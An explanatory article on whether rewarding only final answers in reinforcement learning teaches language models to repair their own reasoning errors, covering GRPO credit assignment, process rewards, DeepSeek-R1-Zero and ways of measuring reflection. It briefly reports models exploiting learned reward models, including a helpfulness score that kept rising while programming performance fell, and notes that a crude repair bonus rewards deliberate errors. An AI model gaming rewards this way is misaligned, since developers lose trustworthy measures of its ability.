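# Whether rewarding only the final answer teaches a language model to recover from its own errors

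## Outcome rewards, process rewards and error recovery

A reasoning model is a large language model that writes out intermediate steps before it gives its answer. Many developers now train such models with reinforcement learning that rewards only a correct final answer. A program checks the answer, and the intermediate steps receive no reward of their own. Models trained this way often write text that looks like self-correction. They recheck a sum, go back to an earlier line, and replace a wrong figure with a right one.

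The best-known example is DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports that behaviours such as self-verification and reflection "seemed to emerge organically" during training, although no reward specifically targeted them. Other researchers have rewarded models for finding and repairing errors, and they report gains. Whether a developer needs such rewards depends on what the model learned without them, which is hard to measure.

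### Training on checkable answers

Training begins with pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across a very large body of text. The resulting base model can continue almost any text, but it may respond to a question with more questions instead of an answer. The usual next stage is supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example responses, such as worked solutions that people have written.

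Reinforcement learning needs no examples to imitate. The model samples its own responses, a person or program scores them, and an update to the model's parameters makes high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. When answers can be checked, a simple rule can do the scoring. In mathematics, a program compares the model's boxed final answer with the known answer. In programming, a compiler runs the code against a set of tests. Guo and colleagues applied this method directly to a base model, without supervised fine-tuning, because they hypothesized that human-defined ways of reasoning might limit what the model could explore. Their reward gave equal weight to whether the model enclosed its reasoning in the required tags. This component gave no guidance on how to reason.

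A rollout is one complete response sampled during training. Its reward means little by itself, since almost any rollout may get an easy question right. Training algorithms therefore convert the reward into an advantage, which is how much better the rollout scored than the average for the same question. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced DeepSeek's algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). GRPO's predecessor trained a second network to estimate that average, while GRPO samples a group of rollouts for the same question and uses their mean reward.

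Guo and colleagues sampled 16 rollouts per question. If 4 reach the right answer and earn 1, and the other 12 earn 0, the mean reward is 0.25, so each right rollout is 0.75 above the mean and each wrong one is 0.25 below it. GRPO divides these differences by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, and the result sets the direction and size of the update.

Every token in a rollout receives the same advantage. If a correct rollout contains a mistake in line two and the repair in line four, the update makes both more likely. One number per rollout cannot solve this problem of credit assignment, which is to work out which parts of a rollout deserve credit for its reward. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (Gan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) points out a worse case, in which all the rollouts in a group are wrong, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing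 from the question.

### One solution under different rewards

A baker makes 6 trays of 14 rolls, sells 27 rolls, and packs the rest in bags of 3. How many bags does she fill? Suppose a model writes the five steps below and makes a subtraction error at step 2. The figures show how each kind of reward might score this solution.

| Step | Text | Outcome reward | Process reward | Recovery-aware reward |
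|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 × 14 = 84 rolls | | 1 | |
| 2 | 84 − 27 = 54 rolls left | | 0 | |
| 3 | 54 ÷ 3 = 18, so 18 bags | | 0 | |
| 4 | Check: 54 + 27 = 81, not 84. So 84 − 27 = 57 | | 0 or 1 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 57 ÷ 3 = 19. Final answer: 19 bags | 1 | 0 or 1 | 1 |

An outcome reward is a training signal that depends only on whether the final answer is correct. The solution above gets a reward of 1. A solution with the right subtraction at step 2 would also get 1, and so would one that reached 19 through two errors that cancelled out.

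A process reward is a training signal attached to intermediate reasoning steps. Reinforcement learning produces far too many rollouts for people to score the steps by hand, so researchers usually train a process reward model to do it. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024) defines its counterpart, the outcome reward model, as a model that estimates the probability that a whole response ends in a correct answer. The labels for training a process reward model may come from human annotators, from a stronger model, or from sampling, in which researchers let a model finish the solution many times from a given step and count how often it reaches the right answer. Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning*, object that a model can reach a right answer from a wrong step, so sampling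 does not measure whether the step is correct. For example, if the model usually catches its slip in step 2, sampling will give that step a high score.

The "0 or 1" in the table reflects a disagreement about what a step label means after an error. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022), annotators marked the first major mistake, and that step and every later one counted as incorrect, so steps 4 and 5 would get no credit. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) supervised its model only up to the first incorrect step, which leaves a repair with no label. Gan and colleagues argue that more recent process reward models still largely treat everything after the first error as invalid. For each step, their own model estimates the probability that it breaks a valid line of reasoning and the probability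 that it repairs a broken one. They define the reasoning as valid again once every error has been resolved, so steps 4 and 5 get full marks.

A recovery-aware reward gives credit for noticing or repairing an error, in addition to the reward for the final answer. The table shows a crude version, a bonus of 0.5 for the repair at step 4. A process reward that gives credit to step 4 is also recovery-aware, so the categories overlap. With the crude bonus, the solution with the slip receives 1.5 and a flawless one receives 1, so the model has an incentive to make errors and then repair them.

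Comparisons of outcome and process signals predate the current reasoning models. At DeepMind, Uesato and colleagues trained a 70-billion-parameter model on grade-school word problems and found similar final-answer error from outcome supervision and from imitating human solutions (23.5% against 22.3% without reward models). The reasoning differed more, though the human ratings were noisy. Among solutions with right answers, 12.4% contained a wrong step in the best model trained on final answers alone, against 3.8% for the best process-based method. At OpenAI, Lightman and colleagues used reward models to pick the best of many sampled solutions to problems from the harder MATH dataset. The process-supervised reward model picked a right solution for 78.2% of problems, clearly more than the outcome-supervised one. They did no reinforcement learning on the model that wrote the solutions, so their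 result doesn't show what a process reward would teach a model to write.

### Noticing, repairing and leaving a right answer alone

Error recovery means that a model marks its own wrong step as wrong in its text, replaces it with a correct one and carries the correction through to the answer. The model also has to leave right answers alone, because a model that revises freely may spoil as many answers as it corrects.

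A model can have one of these abilities without the others. Fan and colleagues trained models to judge finished solutions, with a reward based only on whether the verdict on the whole solution was right. On ProcessBench, a test in which the model must find the first wrong step or declare that there is none, the score of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model rose from 60.3 to 85.2. The model became much better at noticing errors without ever having to repair one. Models can also fail in different ways after a first solution. *FoE* (2026), a study of models that write further solutions after their first, separates true correction from refusal to correct, where the model denies the error or keeps it, and from what it calls "fake correction".

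Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *First Try Matters*, give a way to classify this behaviour in long responses. A candidate answer is one the model reaches in its reasoning before giving its final answer. Reflection is the reasoning after a candidate answer that re-examines it. In the baker problem, 18 is a candidate answer and the reflection starts at step 4. The researchers used a language model to locate the candidate answers and a rule-based program to check each one. Human reviewers accepted 94% of a sample of 426 candidates.

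Corrective reflection changes a wrong answer to a right one, and confirmatory reflection leaves the answer unchanged. Harmful reflection changes a right answer to a wrong one. Kang and colleagues count this last case separately but do not name it. A model may also replace one wrong answer with another, which fits none of these labels.

The scheme does not distinguish a model that keeps a correct answer of 19 from one that keeps a wrong answer of 18, since both count as confirmatory reflection. It also counts reflection only from the first candidate answer onward, so it misses earlier corrections. If the model had corrected 54 to 57 before dividing by 3, it would have recovered from an error, but this would not count as corrective reflection.

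### Why counting "wait" does not measure recovery

Many studies use the quicker method of counting words. Guo and colleagues describe an "aha moment" in the training of DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which they identify by a sudden increase in the word "wait" during reflections. *From Emergence to Control* (2025) counts a response as self-reflective if it contains any term from a list of keywords. In its analysis of DeepSeek-R1 outputs, "wait" made up about 97% of the detections, so the measure detected little besides that word.

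A model can write "wait" where nothing needs repair. *Oops, Wait* (2026) tracks the probability of the answer through a response and finds that "wait" often appears near a sudden jump in that probability. Before the jump, the word usually accompanies reconsidering or extending the reasoning. After it, the model has generally reached its solution and is double-checking or summarising, so a count of "wait" combines both uses.

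Accuracy can also rise while "wait" remains rare. *Inherited, Not Invented* (Kou, Hou and colleagues, 2026) examined 18 outcome-reward training runs on base models that hardly ever wrote the word. Accuracy on a 500-problem mathematics test rose by a median of 42.9 percentage points, and in 17 of the runs the word stayed below 0.05 occurrences per thousand tokens. Counting the word cannot show whether these models learned to repair errors without announcing it or simply made fewer errors.

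Kou and colleagues propose a more direct test. They take the opening steps of a correct solution and make a second copy with one arithmetic error in it. The model continues both copies, and a program records whether a revision marker, such as "wait", "hmm" or "actually", appears within two sentences. The hit rate is the share of faulty copies that draw a marker, and the false-alarm rate is the share of clean copies that do. The statistic d′, from signal detection theory, is the hit rate minus the false-alarm rate after each is converted to a position on a normal curve. Suppose one model writes a marker after 80% of the faulty copies and 75% of the clean ones. Its d′ is about 0.17, so the marker carries almost no information about errors. Another model with rates of 40% and 5% writes far fewer markers but has a d′ of about 1.39.

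This test measures whether a model notices an error, and the false-alarm rate gives some indication of its restraint. The test doesn't measure repair, since a model can write "wait" and then repeat the error. Measuring repair requires following both copies to their final answers. It is also unsafe to rely entirely on another language model to judge this, because Kou and colleagues found that an automated judge of revisions reversed the trend that human annotators saw.

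### The separate claims in the dispute

Arguments about outcome rewards and error recovery tend to run several claims together.

DeepSeek-R1-Zero is the main evidence for the claim that recovery behaviour emerges in training without any reward for individual steps. However, *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found that R1-Zero's base model already wrote some self-reflection before any reinforcement learning, so it is unclear whether training created the behaviour or only made it more frequent.

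Another claim is that the error recovery that emerges from outcome rewards is good enough. Supporting it requires measuring how often a model notices its errors, how often it fixes them, and how often a revision makes a correct answer or step wrong. The standard depends on the use, since a model in a competition needs right answers, while a model used as a tutor also needs to show steps that a student can trust.

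The remaining claim, that added rewards bring an improvement, needs separate evidence for each kind of improvement. An added reward might raise accuracy, efficiency (reaching the same accuracy with shorter responses or less training), or faithfulness (the degree to which the written reasoning reflects what produced the answer). A gain of one kind is poor evidence for another. In the early DeepMind results, two training methods had similar accuracy on final answers but differed widely in how sound their steps were. Even sound steps need not be the ones that produced the answer.

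Any of these claims can be true while the others are false. A model might learn to check its work from outcome rewards alone, then use checking mainly to confirm its first answer. It might instead have learned to check during pretraining and still recover well. If a model recovers poorly, an extra reward may not help. Guo and colleagues chose not to use learned reward models for reasoning tasks, whether to score outcomes or steps, because they had seen models exploit such reward models during large-scale training to get unearned reward. A model that already recovers well might still do so in fewer tokens with an added reward.

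## How a reward for the final answer can reinforce a correction

A reward for the final answer does not identify which part of a response earned it, but it can still make corrections more common, because responses with a useful correction reach the right answer more often than responses without one. The effect is weak in any single comparison between responses.

### One GRPO update, step by step

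DeepSeek's preprint on R1-Zero, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), gives the training settings. At each step the model answered 32 questions 16 times each, which makes 512 rollouts, and the run lasted 10,400 steps. GRPO turned the 16 rewards for each question into advantages:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r)

Here rᵢ is the reward of rollout i, and mean(r) and std(r) are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. In the earlier case of 4 right rollouts out of 16, the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right rollout has an advantage of 0.75/0.43 = 1.73 and each wrong one has −0.25/0.43 = −0.58. The advantages in a group always sum to zero.

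Next, for every token, the algorithm computes the parameter change that would make that token more likely given all the text before it. It multiplies this change by the token's advantage, so a positive advantage makes the token more likely in that context and a negative one makes it less likely. It then adds up the results over all tokens and rollouts to get the direction in which to move the parameters. GRPO also limits how far the model moves. Clipping removes the incentive to change a token's probability beyond a set ratio, and a penalty discourages the model from drifting from a reference copy of itself, which DeepSeek refreshed every 400 steps.

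As the previous section noted, all the tokens in a rollout share one advantage. Mishra, Chakraborty and Kapusuzoglu (2026) prove this in *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization*. The reward arrives only at the end, so the reward still to come is the same at every token. GRPO subtracts a single baseline per question from this, so the advantage is also the same at every token.

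In the baker solution, the slip at step 2 and the repair at step 4 therefore both get +1.73. If a model instead reaches 19 and then wrongly changes it to 18, every token gets −0.58, including the correct subtraction. *TACO* (2026) describes the same problem in models that call software tools, where the update penalises a correct early call whenever a later call makes the answer wrong.

GRPO's predecessor, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), could in principle give the tokens in the error and the correction different advantages, because it uses a second network to estimate the expected reward from each point in the response. Accurate estimates would fall at the error and rise at the correction. According to *DeepSeekMath*, GRPO omits this network because it is usually about as large as the model being trained and is hard to make accurate at every token when only the last token receives a reward.

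### Why the slip usually loses on balance

Outcome rewards teach errors less effectively than corrections. One rollout may reinforce an error, but most other rollouts containing the same error will fail, and their updates will discourage it.

Sullivan and Koller (2025), in *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model*, prove that when rollouts begin with identical text, their combined update on that text is the same as if each of its tokens had received a step reward equal to the average success of those rollouts. Suppose that six of 16 rollouts on the baker problem are identical up to and including the slip, and only one of them repairs it. Nine of the other ten also reach the correct answer, 19, so ten rollouts are right in all. A right rollout then has an advantage of 0.77 and a wrong one −1.29. The slip gets 0.77 once and −1.29 five times, a total of about −5.7. The repair appears only in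 the one rollout that recovers, so it gets +0.77. The update therefore discourages the slip and encourages the repair, although the reward depends only on the final answer.

Training penalizes the slip less when the model recovers from it more often. If all six rollouts had repaired the slip, they would have succeeded more often than the other ten, and training would have made the slip more likely. As a model gets better at repairing an error, outcome rewards do less to stop it from making that error.

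The proof assumes that every token counts equally in the update, that the model takes one update per batch, and that the rollouts' openings match token for token. In a training run with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, Sullivan and Koller found some shared text in all but 12 of 6,700 groups of six rollouts, but a few shared words were enough for a group to count. A slip deep in a long response will often come after the rollouts have diverged, and then the averaging has to happen over many updates. Mishra and colleagues derive that the final reward is an unbiased but very noisy estimate of how good each token choice was, so over enough rollouts each choice becomes more or less likely according to how it changes the chance of a right answer.

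The same reasoning applies to the decision to check. In *The Two-Stage Decision-Sampling Hypothesis*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) treat a response as a loop in which the model writes a candidate answer and then either stops or tries again. The probability of the whole response is the product of the probabilities of the answers and the stop-or-retry decisions, so the rollout's advantage multiplies the gradient of both. They call this "balanced" credit and see it as the reason reinforcement learning can teach a model when to revise. Mishra and colleagues call uniform credit a failure. Both descriptions fit the mathematics, because the decision to check gets as strong a training signal as the answer does, and no single rollout shows which of them was responsible for the result.

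Zhao and colleagues contrast this with training that penalises distance from a reference model's text. An attempt at an answer takes hundreds of tokens, while a decision about whether to revise takes only a few, so most of the penalty falls on the attempts. They argue that supervised fine-tuning resembles such a penalty, and so teaches models to write reflective phrases but not when to revise. In their arithmetic experiments, they attribute the better generalisation of reinforcement learning mainly to better decisions. However, they identify decisions by phrases such as "let me recompute", so their method has some of the same weaknesses as counting words.

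### When a check pays

A draft is the model's first candidate answer. Let p be the probability that the draft is wrong, c the probability that a check corrects a wrong draft, and h the probability that a check makes a right draft wrong. In the previous section's terms, c is the rate of corrective reflection among wrong drafts, and h is the rate of harmful reflection among right ones.

Without a check, the model is right with probability 1 − p. With a check, it is right if the draft was right and survived, which has probability (1 − p)(1 − h), or if the draft was wrong and the check repaired it, which has probability pc. Subtracting the accuracy without a check leaves

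gain from checking = pc − (1 − p)h

Suppose 30% of drafts are wrong (p = 0.30), and checking fixes 10% of the wrong drafts (c = 0.10) and breaks 1% of the right ones (h = 0.01). Checking then fixes 3.0% of all responses and breaks 0.7%, so accuracy rises from 0.700 to 0.723. Checking raises accuracy only if c is more than (1 − p)/p times h, which is 2.3 times here. This ratio is above 1 whenever most drafts are right, because there are then more answers to break than to fix.

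Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, measured the quantities in this formula. They had models answer questions and then re-examine their answers without outside feedback. The fraction of wrong first answers that became right is c, and the fraction of right first answers that became wrong is h. BBEH is a benchmark of difficult reasoning tasks, and SAT tasks require finding true-or-false values that satisfy a logical formula.

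| Model and task | p | c | h | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5, BBEH multiple choice | 0.65 | 0.20 | 0.38 | −0.5 |
| DeepSeek V3.1, BBEH multiple choice | 0.61 | 0.11 | 0.08 | +3.8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview, BBEH multiple choice | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.03 | +1.1 |
| DeepSeek V3.1, SAT | 0.21 | 0.68 | 0.005 | +14.1 |

Claude Haiku 4.5 repaired a larger share of its wrong answers than DeepSeek V3.1 did on the same questions, but its accuracy still fell because it changed more than a third of its right answers to wrong ones. The drop is small enough to be noise. Gemini repaired a quarter of its errors but gained only about one point because it made few errors. SAT problems favour revision because a model can test a proposed solution directly against the formula, so it rarely abandons a right one. These models revised because a prompt told them to, and a model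 that checks in the middle of its own reasoning may fix and introduce errors at different rates.

### How weak the signal is

Suppose a model with p = 0.30, c = 0.10 and h = 0.01 writes 16 rollouts for a question, and eight of them include a check. On average, 72.3% of the rollouts with a check are right, compared with 70.0% of those without. The update has to detect this gap of 2.3 percentage points from 16 rewards of 0 or 1.

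The standard error of the difference between the two groups is

√(0.723 × 0.277/8 + 0.700 × 0.300/8) ≈ 0.2265

or about 0.23, ten times the gain. On any single question the comparison between the rollouts that check and the rest is little better than a coin toss. Averaging over N questions divides the standard error by √N, so the gain reaches two standard errors when N = (2 × 0.2265/0.023)², which is about 390 questions or 6,200 rollouts.

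R1-Zero trained on 32 questions per step, so 390 questions take about 12 of its 10,400 steps. Each update moves the model a little, mostly at random, but the small consistent part accumulates even before the gain is statistically clear. A signal this weak is therefore enough to teach checking over a long run, though a small reproduction with a few hundred questions might never show it.

The calculation assumes that every question has the same p, c and h, that the rollouts are independent, and that the model doesn't change over the 390 questions. It also assumes that half the rollouts check their drafts, regardless of what the drafts look like. If only one in 16 checks, the number of questions rises to about 1,600.

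A good policy would check more often when the draft looks doubtful. Comparing rollouts with and without checks would then be misleading, because the rollouts with checks started from worse drafts. The policy gradient avoids this problem on average because it compares checking with stopping after the same draft. Checking a wrong draft raises the expected reward by 0.10, while checking a right one lowers it by 0.01. If the model can distinguish wrong drafts from right ones, even imperfectly, outcome rewards can teach it to check selectively. With perfect selection, the average gain over all drafts would rise from 0.023 to 0.030.

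### What the reward favours as drafts improve

The same formula shows how strongly an outcome reward favours a right first draft over a good check. If the model always checks, its accuracy is (1 − p)(1 − h) + pc. With the numbers above, lowering p by one percentage point adds 0.89 points to accuracy, lowering h by a point adds 0.70, and raising c by a point adds 0.30. Improving first drafts by a point therefore raises accuracy about three times as much as improving repair by a point, though the formula doesn't measure which is easier to learn.

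As drafts improve, checking helps less and eventually does more harm than good. In the table, c stays at 0.10 and h at 0.01, and only p changes.

| Share of drafts that are wrong (p) | Gain from checking | Questions needed to reach two standard errors |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | +0.045 | about 120 |
| 0.30 | +0.023 | about 390 |
| 0.10 | +0.001 | about 90,000 |
| 0.05 | −0.0045 | about 2,400, against checking |

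Checking neither raises nor lowers the expected reward when about 9% of drafts are wrong. When fewer are wrong, the reward slightly discourages it. Questions that the model nearly always gets right also contribute to training less often. With 5% of drafts wrong, all 16 rollouts are right on roughly 44% of questions, so every advantage on those questions is zero. Mishra and colleagues describe this as a natural curriculum, because only questions with mixed results contribute to learning.

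In practice, c and h would change during training. Updates that improve drafts can also raise c and lower h, which would keep checking worthwhile for longer. But the errors that survive training are probably the hardest for the model to detect, which would lower c. A developer can also raise p again by supplying harder questions. Still, the table suggests why a model trained on questions it already answers well may learn little about recovery.

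A check that never repairs or breaks anything has c = 0 and h = 0, so its gain is zero. It gets positive credit in right rollouts and negative credit in wrong ones, and over time the two cancel. Its frequency can still drift in either direction, and this drift is separate from the bias towards longer wrong answers that Liu and colleagues found in GRPO. R1-Zero's reward included nothing for brevity, so it gave the model no reason to drop such a check. The main limit was the cap on response length, which was 32,768 tokens until step 8,200 and 65,536 afterwards.

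Several later methods assign reward differently. Some add a bonus when a second answer improves on the first, and others, including *Know When to Stop* (2026), credit each segment of a response separately.

### A correction must appear before training can reinforce it

The explanation so far assumes that some rollouts already contain a check that works, because an update can only change the probability of text that the model has sampled. More generally, Liu and colleagues argue that if a model can't sample a single response with the right answer, there is no reward signal and reinforcement learning cannot improve it. They tested how often base models solved a problem at least once in eight attempts, and all the models did so often enough to be trainable.

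A right final answer counts as recovery only if the rollout also contains a wrong draft, a check and a successful repair. With p = 0.30, c = 0.10 and checks in half of the rollouts, 1.5% of rollouts contain all three, or about eight in a batch of 512. If the base model checks only once in a thousand rollouts, the rate falls to about one in 33,000, or one repair every 65 steps at the same batch size. A language model gives almost any sentence some tiny probability, so in practice a repair that is "never sampled" is one too rare to appear in a run of that length.

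Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) found evidence for this condition in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*. They trained two base models of similar size, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, on Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers with arithmetic to reach a target. Both models started with similarly low scores and received identical training, with a reward for verified solutions. Qwen ended at about 60% and Llama at about 30%. Before training, Qwen already verified its work and backtracked from failed attempts much more often than Llama did.

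The researchers then intervened. They fine-tuned Llama on a small set of Countdown solutions that another model had written to include backtracking, and repeated the reinforcement learning. Llama now matched or exceeded Qwen. Two further conditions help to explain why:

- Fine-tuning on empty reasoning, or on placeholder text as long as the real examples, left Llama at roughly 30 to 35%. Extra length alone did not help.
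- Fine-tuning on examples that showed the right behaviours but ended in wrong answers worked as well as fine-tuning on correct ones. Llama apparently needed the habit of backtracking more than it needed correct solutions to copy.

When the examples combined several habits, training strengthened backtracking and verification and weakened others, such as working backwards from the target. The formula predicts this for a game like Countdown, where a player can confirm a total by arithmetic and has little reason to abandon a right answer. Training on other tasks may strengthen different habits. The experiment covered one game and two small models. It used PPO instead of GRPO, although Gandhi and colleagues say that performance was similar across algorithms.

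A model can also sample a good continuation and still fail to learn it. Sullivan and Koller built a toy task in which a small model, GPT-2, chose left or right four times. One path received a reward of 1, every other path with the same first move received −1, and all remaining paths received 0.7. In five runs, models trained with ordinary GRPO found the best path early, but it never appeared in the last 50 steps. The shared first move failed so often that the updates suppressed it, along with the one successful path that began with it. When Sullivan and Koller divided each token's weight by the number of rollouts that shared it, the best path made up about 75% of responses at the end. A developer would want training to suppress an opening that usually fails if it is an arithmetic slip, but not if it is a sound, difficult method that succeeds only when the model checks its work.

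Before reinforcement learning, Gandhi and colleagues also continued Llama's pretraining on 8.3 million tokens of mathematical web text, selected for verification and backtracking and rewritten as worked answers. Llama then improved about as much as Qwen under the same reward, while a control version trained on equally mathematical text with few of these behaviours improved little.

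## What DeepSeek-R1-Zero learned and what its base model could already do

An outcome reward can only reinforce text that the model already writes at least occasionally, so what DeepSeek-R1-Zero learned depends on what its base model could do before training. DeepSeek counted reflective words and found that they became much more common during training. Liu and colleagues sampled the base model and found that it already sometimes wrote reflections on its work. These findings are compatible, but there is disagreement about how much of R1-Zero's self-correction came from the reward, and how much from pretraining, the length limit or the training algorithm.

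### The R1-Zero run

DeepSeek started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a 671-billion-parameter model it had pretrained on 14.8 trillion tokens. During reinforcement learning, DeepSeek used a fixed prompt to instruct the model to write its reasoning and then its answer, each in its own pair of tags. The prompt didn't include a suggested method or an instruction to check the work.

The reward combined a rule-checked score for the answer with a format score for using the tags. GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward from each rollout's reward, so once every rollout in a group uses the tags, the format score cancels out and the training signal depends only on whether the answer is right.

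The preprint *DeepSeek-R1* tracks accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for strong high-school students. R1-Zero's average accuracy on a single attempt rose from 15.6% at the start of training to 77.9% at the end. Taking the most common answer from several attempts raised the final figure to 86.7%.

DeepSeek also broke down the results on MATH, a dataset of competition problems in five levels of difficulty. Accuracy on levels 1 to 3 quickly reached 90 to 95% and stayed there. It rose from about 78% to 95% on level 4, and from about 55% to 90% on level 5. The model had the most room to improve on the hard problems, where a working check would also have the most wrong drafts to repair.

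DeepSeek measured reflection by counting ten words that three experts had agreed on: "wait", "mistake", "however", "but", "retry", "error", "verify", "wrong", "evaluate" and "check". The count rose 5- to 7-fold over the run. But the model hardly used "wait" early on, used it occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and used it far more after step 8,000. DeepSeek concluded that the model learns different forms of reflection at specific stages of its development.

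However, DeepSeek changed the training conditions at almost the same time. At about step 8,200 it doubled the maximum response length, and it reports that both accuracy and response length jumped as a result. A response that hits the limit before giving an answer earns no accuracy reward. The old limit was more likely to cut off responses that reconsidered their work many times, so training would have discouraged reconsidering. After the change, more of these responses could finish and earn the reward.

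The higher limit may therefore explain part of the rise in "wait", but it can't explain all of it, since the word had begun to appear thousands of steps earlier. DeepSeek says only that the sharp rise came "after step 8000", which is too imprecise to show whether it began before the limit was raised. Separating the two causes would take a second run with a constant limit.

### Why DeepSeek used no learned reward model

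DeepSeek says it did not use learned reward models to score reasoning partly because retraining them takes a lot of computing power and complicates the training process. Its other reason was that the language model can exploit them, as the first section mentioned.

It also makes two objections to process reward models. It is hard to define where one step of general reasoning ends and the next begins. It is also hard to tell whether an intermediate step is correct, because labels from other models may be poor and people can't label enough steps by hand.

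DeepSeek argues against PPO's second network because it has to predict the final reward from an unfinished response. In a long response the model may later revise or contradict what it has written, so the unfinished text is weak evidence about the result. Scoring unfinished responses therefore gets harder as a model gets better at repairing its errors. In the baker problem, a network that gave the solution a low score after the slip at step 2 would be wrong if the model usually caught the slip.

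These objections rest more on reasoning than on evidence. The only case of exploitation DeepSeek documents involves a helpfulness reward model used to train R1. As training continued, the helpfulness score kept rising while R1's performance on competitive programming fell. DeepSeek lists process reward models among its unsuccessful attempts, but gives no results from a run that used one. It accepts that they are good at choosing among finished responses, and says its own failures don't mean the approach can't work. R1-Zero reached 77.9% without a process reward, but that doesn't show how it would have done with one.

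### R1 learned its reflective style partly from examples

DeepSeek-R1, the model DeepSeek released for general use, is a poor test of whether reflection emerges from outcome rewards, because its training began with supervised fine-tuning on a small set of examples that DeepSeek calls cold-start data. DeepSeek trained R1 in several stages because R1-Zero's responses were hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese.

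To make this set, DeepSeek collected thousands of questions, sampled several R1-Zero responses to each, and kept the readable ones with correct answers. Human annotators rewrote some of them in a natural, conversational style. A language model then rewrote more in the same way, and people checked the results. DeepSeek preferred reasoning that starts with understanding the problem and then includes reflection and verification. The text was in the first person, so R1 writes "I" more often, while R1-Zero tends to write "we" or avoid pronouns.

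R1 then went through reinforcement learning, a second round of supervised fine-tuning on about 800,000 examples, and more reinforcement learning. The later stages rewarded R1 for staying in one language and, for general questions, used reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness. DeepSeek warns that the vivid reasoning style mainly reflects "DeepSeek-engineered heuristics" and may lead users to trust the model too much.

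When R1 writes "wait", it may be imitating the cold-start examples it was trained on. This limits what studies of R1's wording can show, including the earlier finding that "wait" made up about 97% of detected reflections in its outputs. The same applies to smaller models that other developers train on R1's responses. The cold-start examples began as R1-Zero's own reasoning, so the reward partly shaped them, but people and another model selected and rewrote them before R1 learned from them.

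After the first round of fine-tuning on the examples, the model scored 59.0% on AIME 2024, well below R1-Zero's 77.9%. DeepSeek attributes the drop to the small number of examples. The finished R1 scored 79.8%, only slightly above R1-Zero. The extra stages mainly improved readability, instruction-following and general usefulness, though R1 also improved considerably on programming.

### Reflection in base models

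DeepSeek pretrained V3-Base on web pages and e-books that included a large amount of mathematics and code, which DeepSeek believes gave the model "a significant volume of reasoning trace data". DeepSeek did not deliberately add any machine-written data, but some of the web pages contained many answers generated by OpenAI models.

In February 2025, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) looked for reflection directly in base models in a pilot study, *There May Not be Aha Moment in R1-Zero-like Training*. They gave 500 MATH questions to base models from several developers and sampled eight responses to each question at each of ten settings of temperature, which controls how random the sampling is. They searched the resulting 40,000 responses for phrases such as "recheck" and "try again", but left out "wait" because it often appeared where the model was not reflecting.

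Models from the Qwen2.5, DeepSeek-Math and Rho-Math families all wrote such phrases without any reinforcement learning, but Llama-3.1-8B did not. The models that wrote them did so more often at higher temperatures. The researchers say the "aha moment" appears at epoch 0, before training starts.

The pilot study did not include V3-Base, the model from which DeepSeek trained R1-Zero. Liu and colleagues tested it in March on 500 MATH questions, using R1-Zero's prompt. To detect self-reflection, they combined a keyword search with a language model's judgment, so that each method could filter out some of the other's mistakes. V3-Base produced what they call "a decent amount" of self-reflection. In one response it stops counting the numbers in Pascal's triangle, writes that it is overthinking, and starts again. In another it finds that an equation has no valid solution and goes back to look for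 an error.

Liu and colleagues use "self-reflection" for any passage that revisits the solution or questions an assumption, so the term includes rechecking before the model has reached a candidate answer. They also mark a question as reflective if at least one of its eight responses reflects, which makes the behaviour look more common than it is in single responses. If only 5% of responses reflected, and did so independently, about 34% of questions would be marked. The result shows that V3-Base could reflect and that DeepSeek would have sampled such text during training, but it is much weaker evidence of how often the model reflected.

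Some findings also depend on how the researchers counted. The pilot study found no reflective phrases in Llama-3.1-8B's responses, while the March paper lists "think again" as a phrase Llama models often use.

#### Superficial self-reflection

A base model can write a reflection without improving its answer. In the pilot study, Liu and colleagues read responses from Qwen2.5-Math-7B and found that when the model reflected, it confirmed a right answer, corrected a wrong thought, changed a right answer to a wrong one, or kept reflecting without reaching a valid answer. In one response, it replaced the right answer, x = 12, with x = 4. Liu and colleagues call reflections that end in a wrong answer, or in none, superficial self-reflection.

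They then counted reflective phrases in the responses of a smaller model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. Most of the phrases appeared in responses with wrong answers at every temperature tested. They concluded that base models are prone to superficial self-reflection.

The count supports this only weakly. In the March paper, the same model solved 33.0% of a 500-problem MATH test with the prompt that the pilot study used for Qwen models. If about two-thirds of a model's answers are wrong, most of its reflections will be in wrong answers even if reflecting helps. A fair test would compare the same draft with and without a reflection. The individual examples are better evidence, since they show that base models write harmful reflections.

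#### How the prompt affects the starting point

The score before training depends on the prompt, and a bad prompt makes the gain from reinforcement learning look larger. Liu and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on five mathematics benchmarks, where it averaged 33.1% given only the question and 7.9% given R1-Zero's prompt. The 7-billion-parameter version fell from 38.2% to 0.0%.

Reinforcement learning on a suitable set of questions brought the smaller model to about 40% with either prompt. A developer who started with R1-Zero's prompt would measure a gain of about 32 points, but about 25 of them would come from recovering ability that the prompt had suppressed. Liu and colleagues suspect that Qwen2.5 models saw questions joined to their answers in pretraining, because the models readily answer questions without any prompt.

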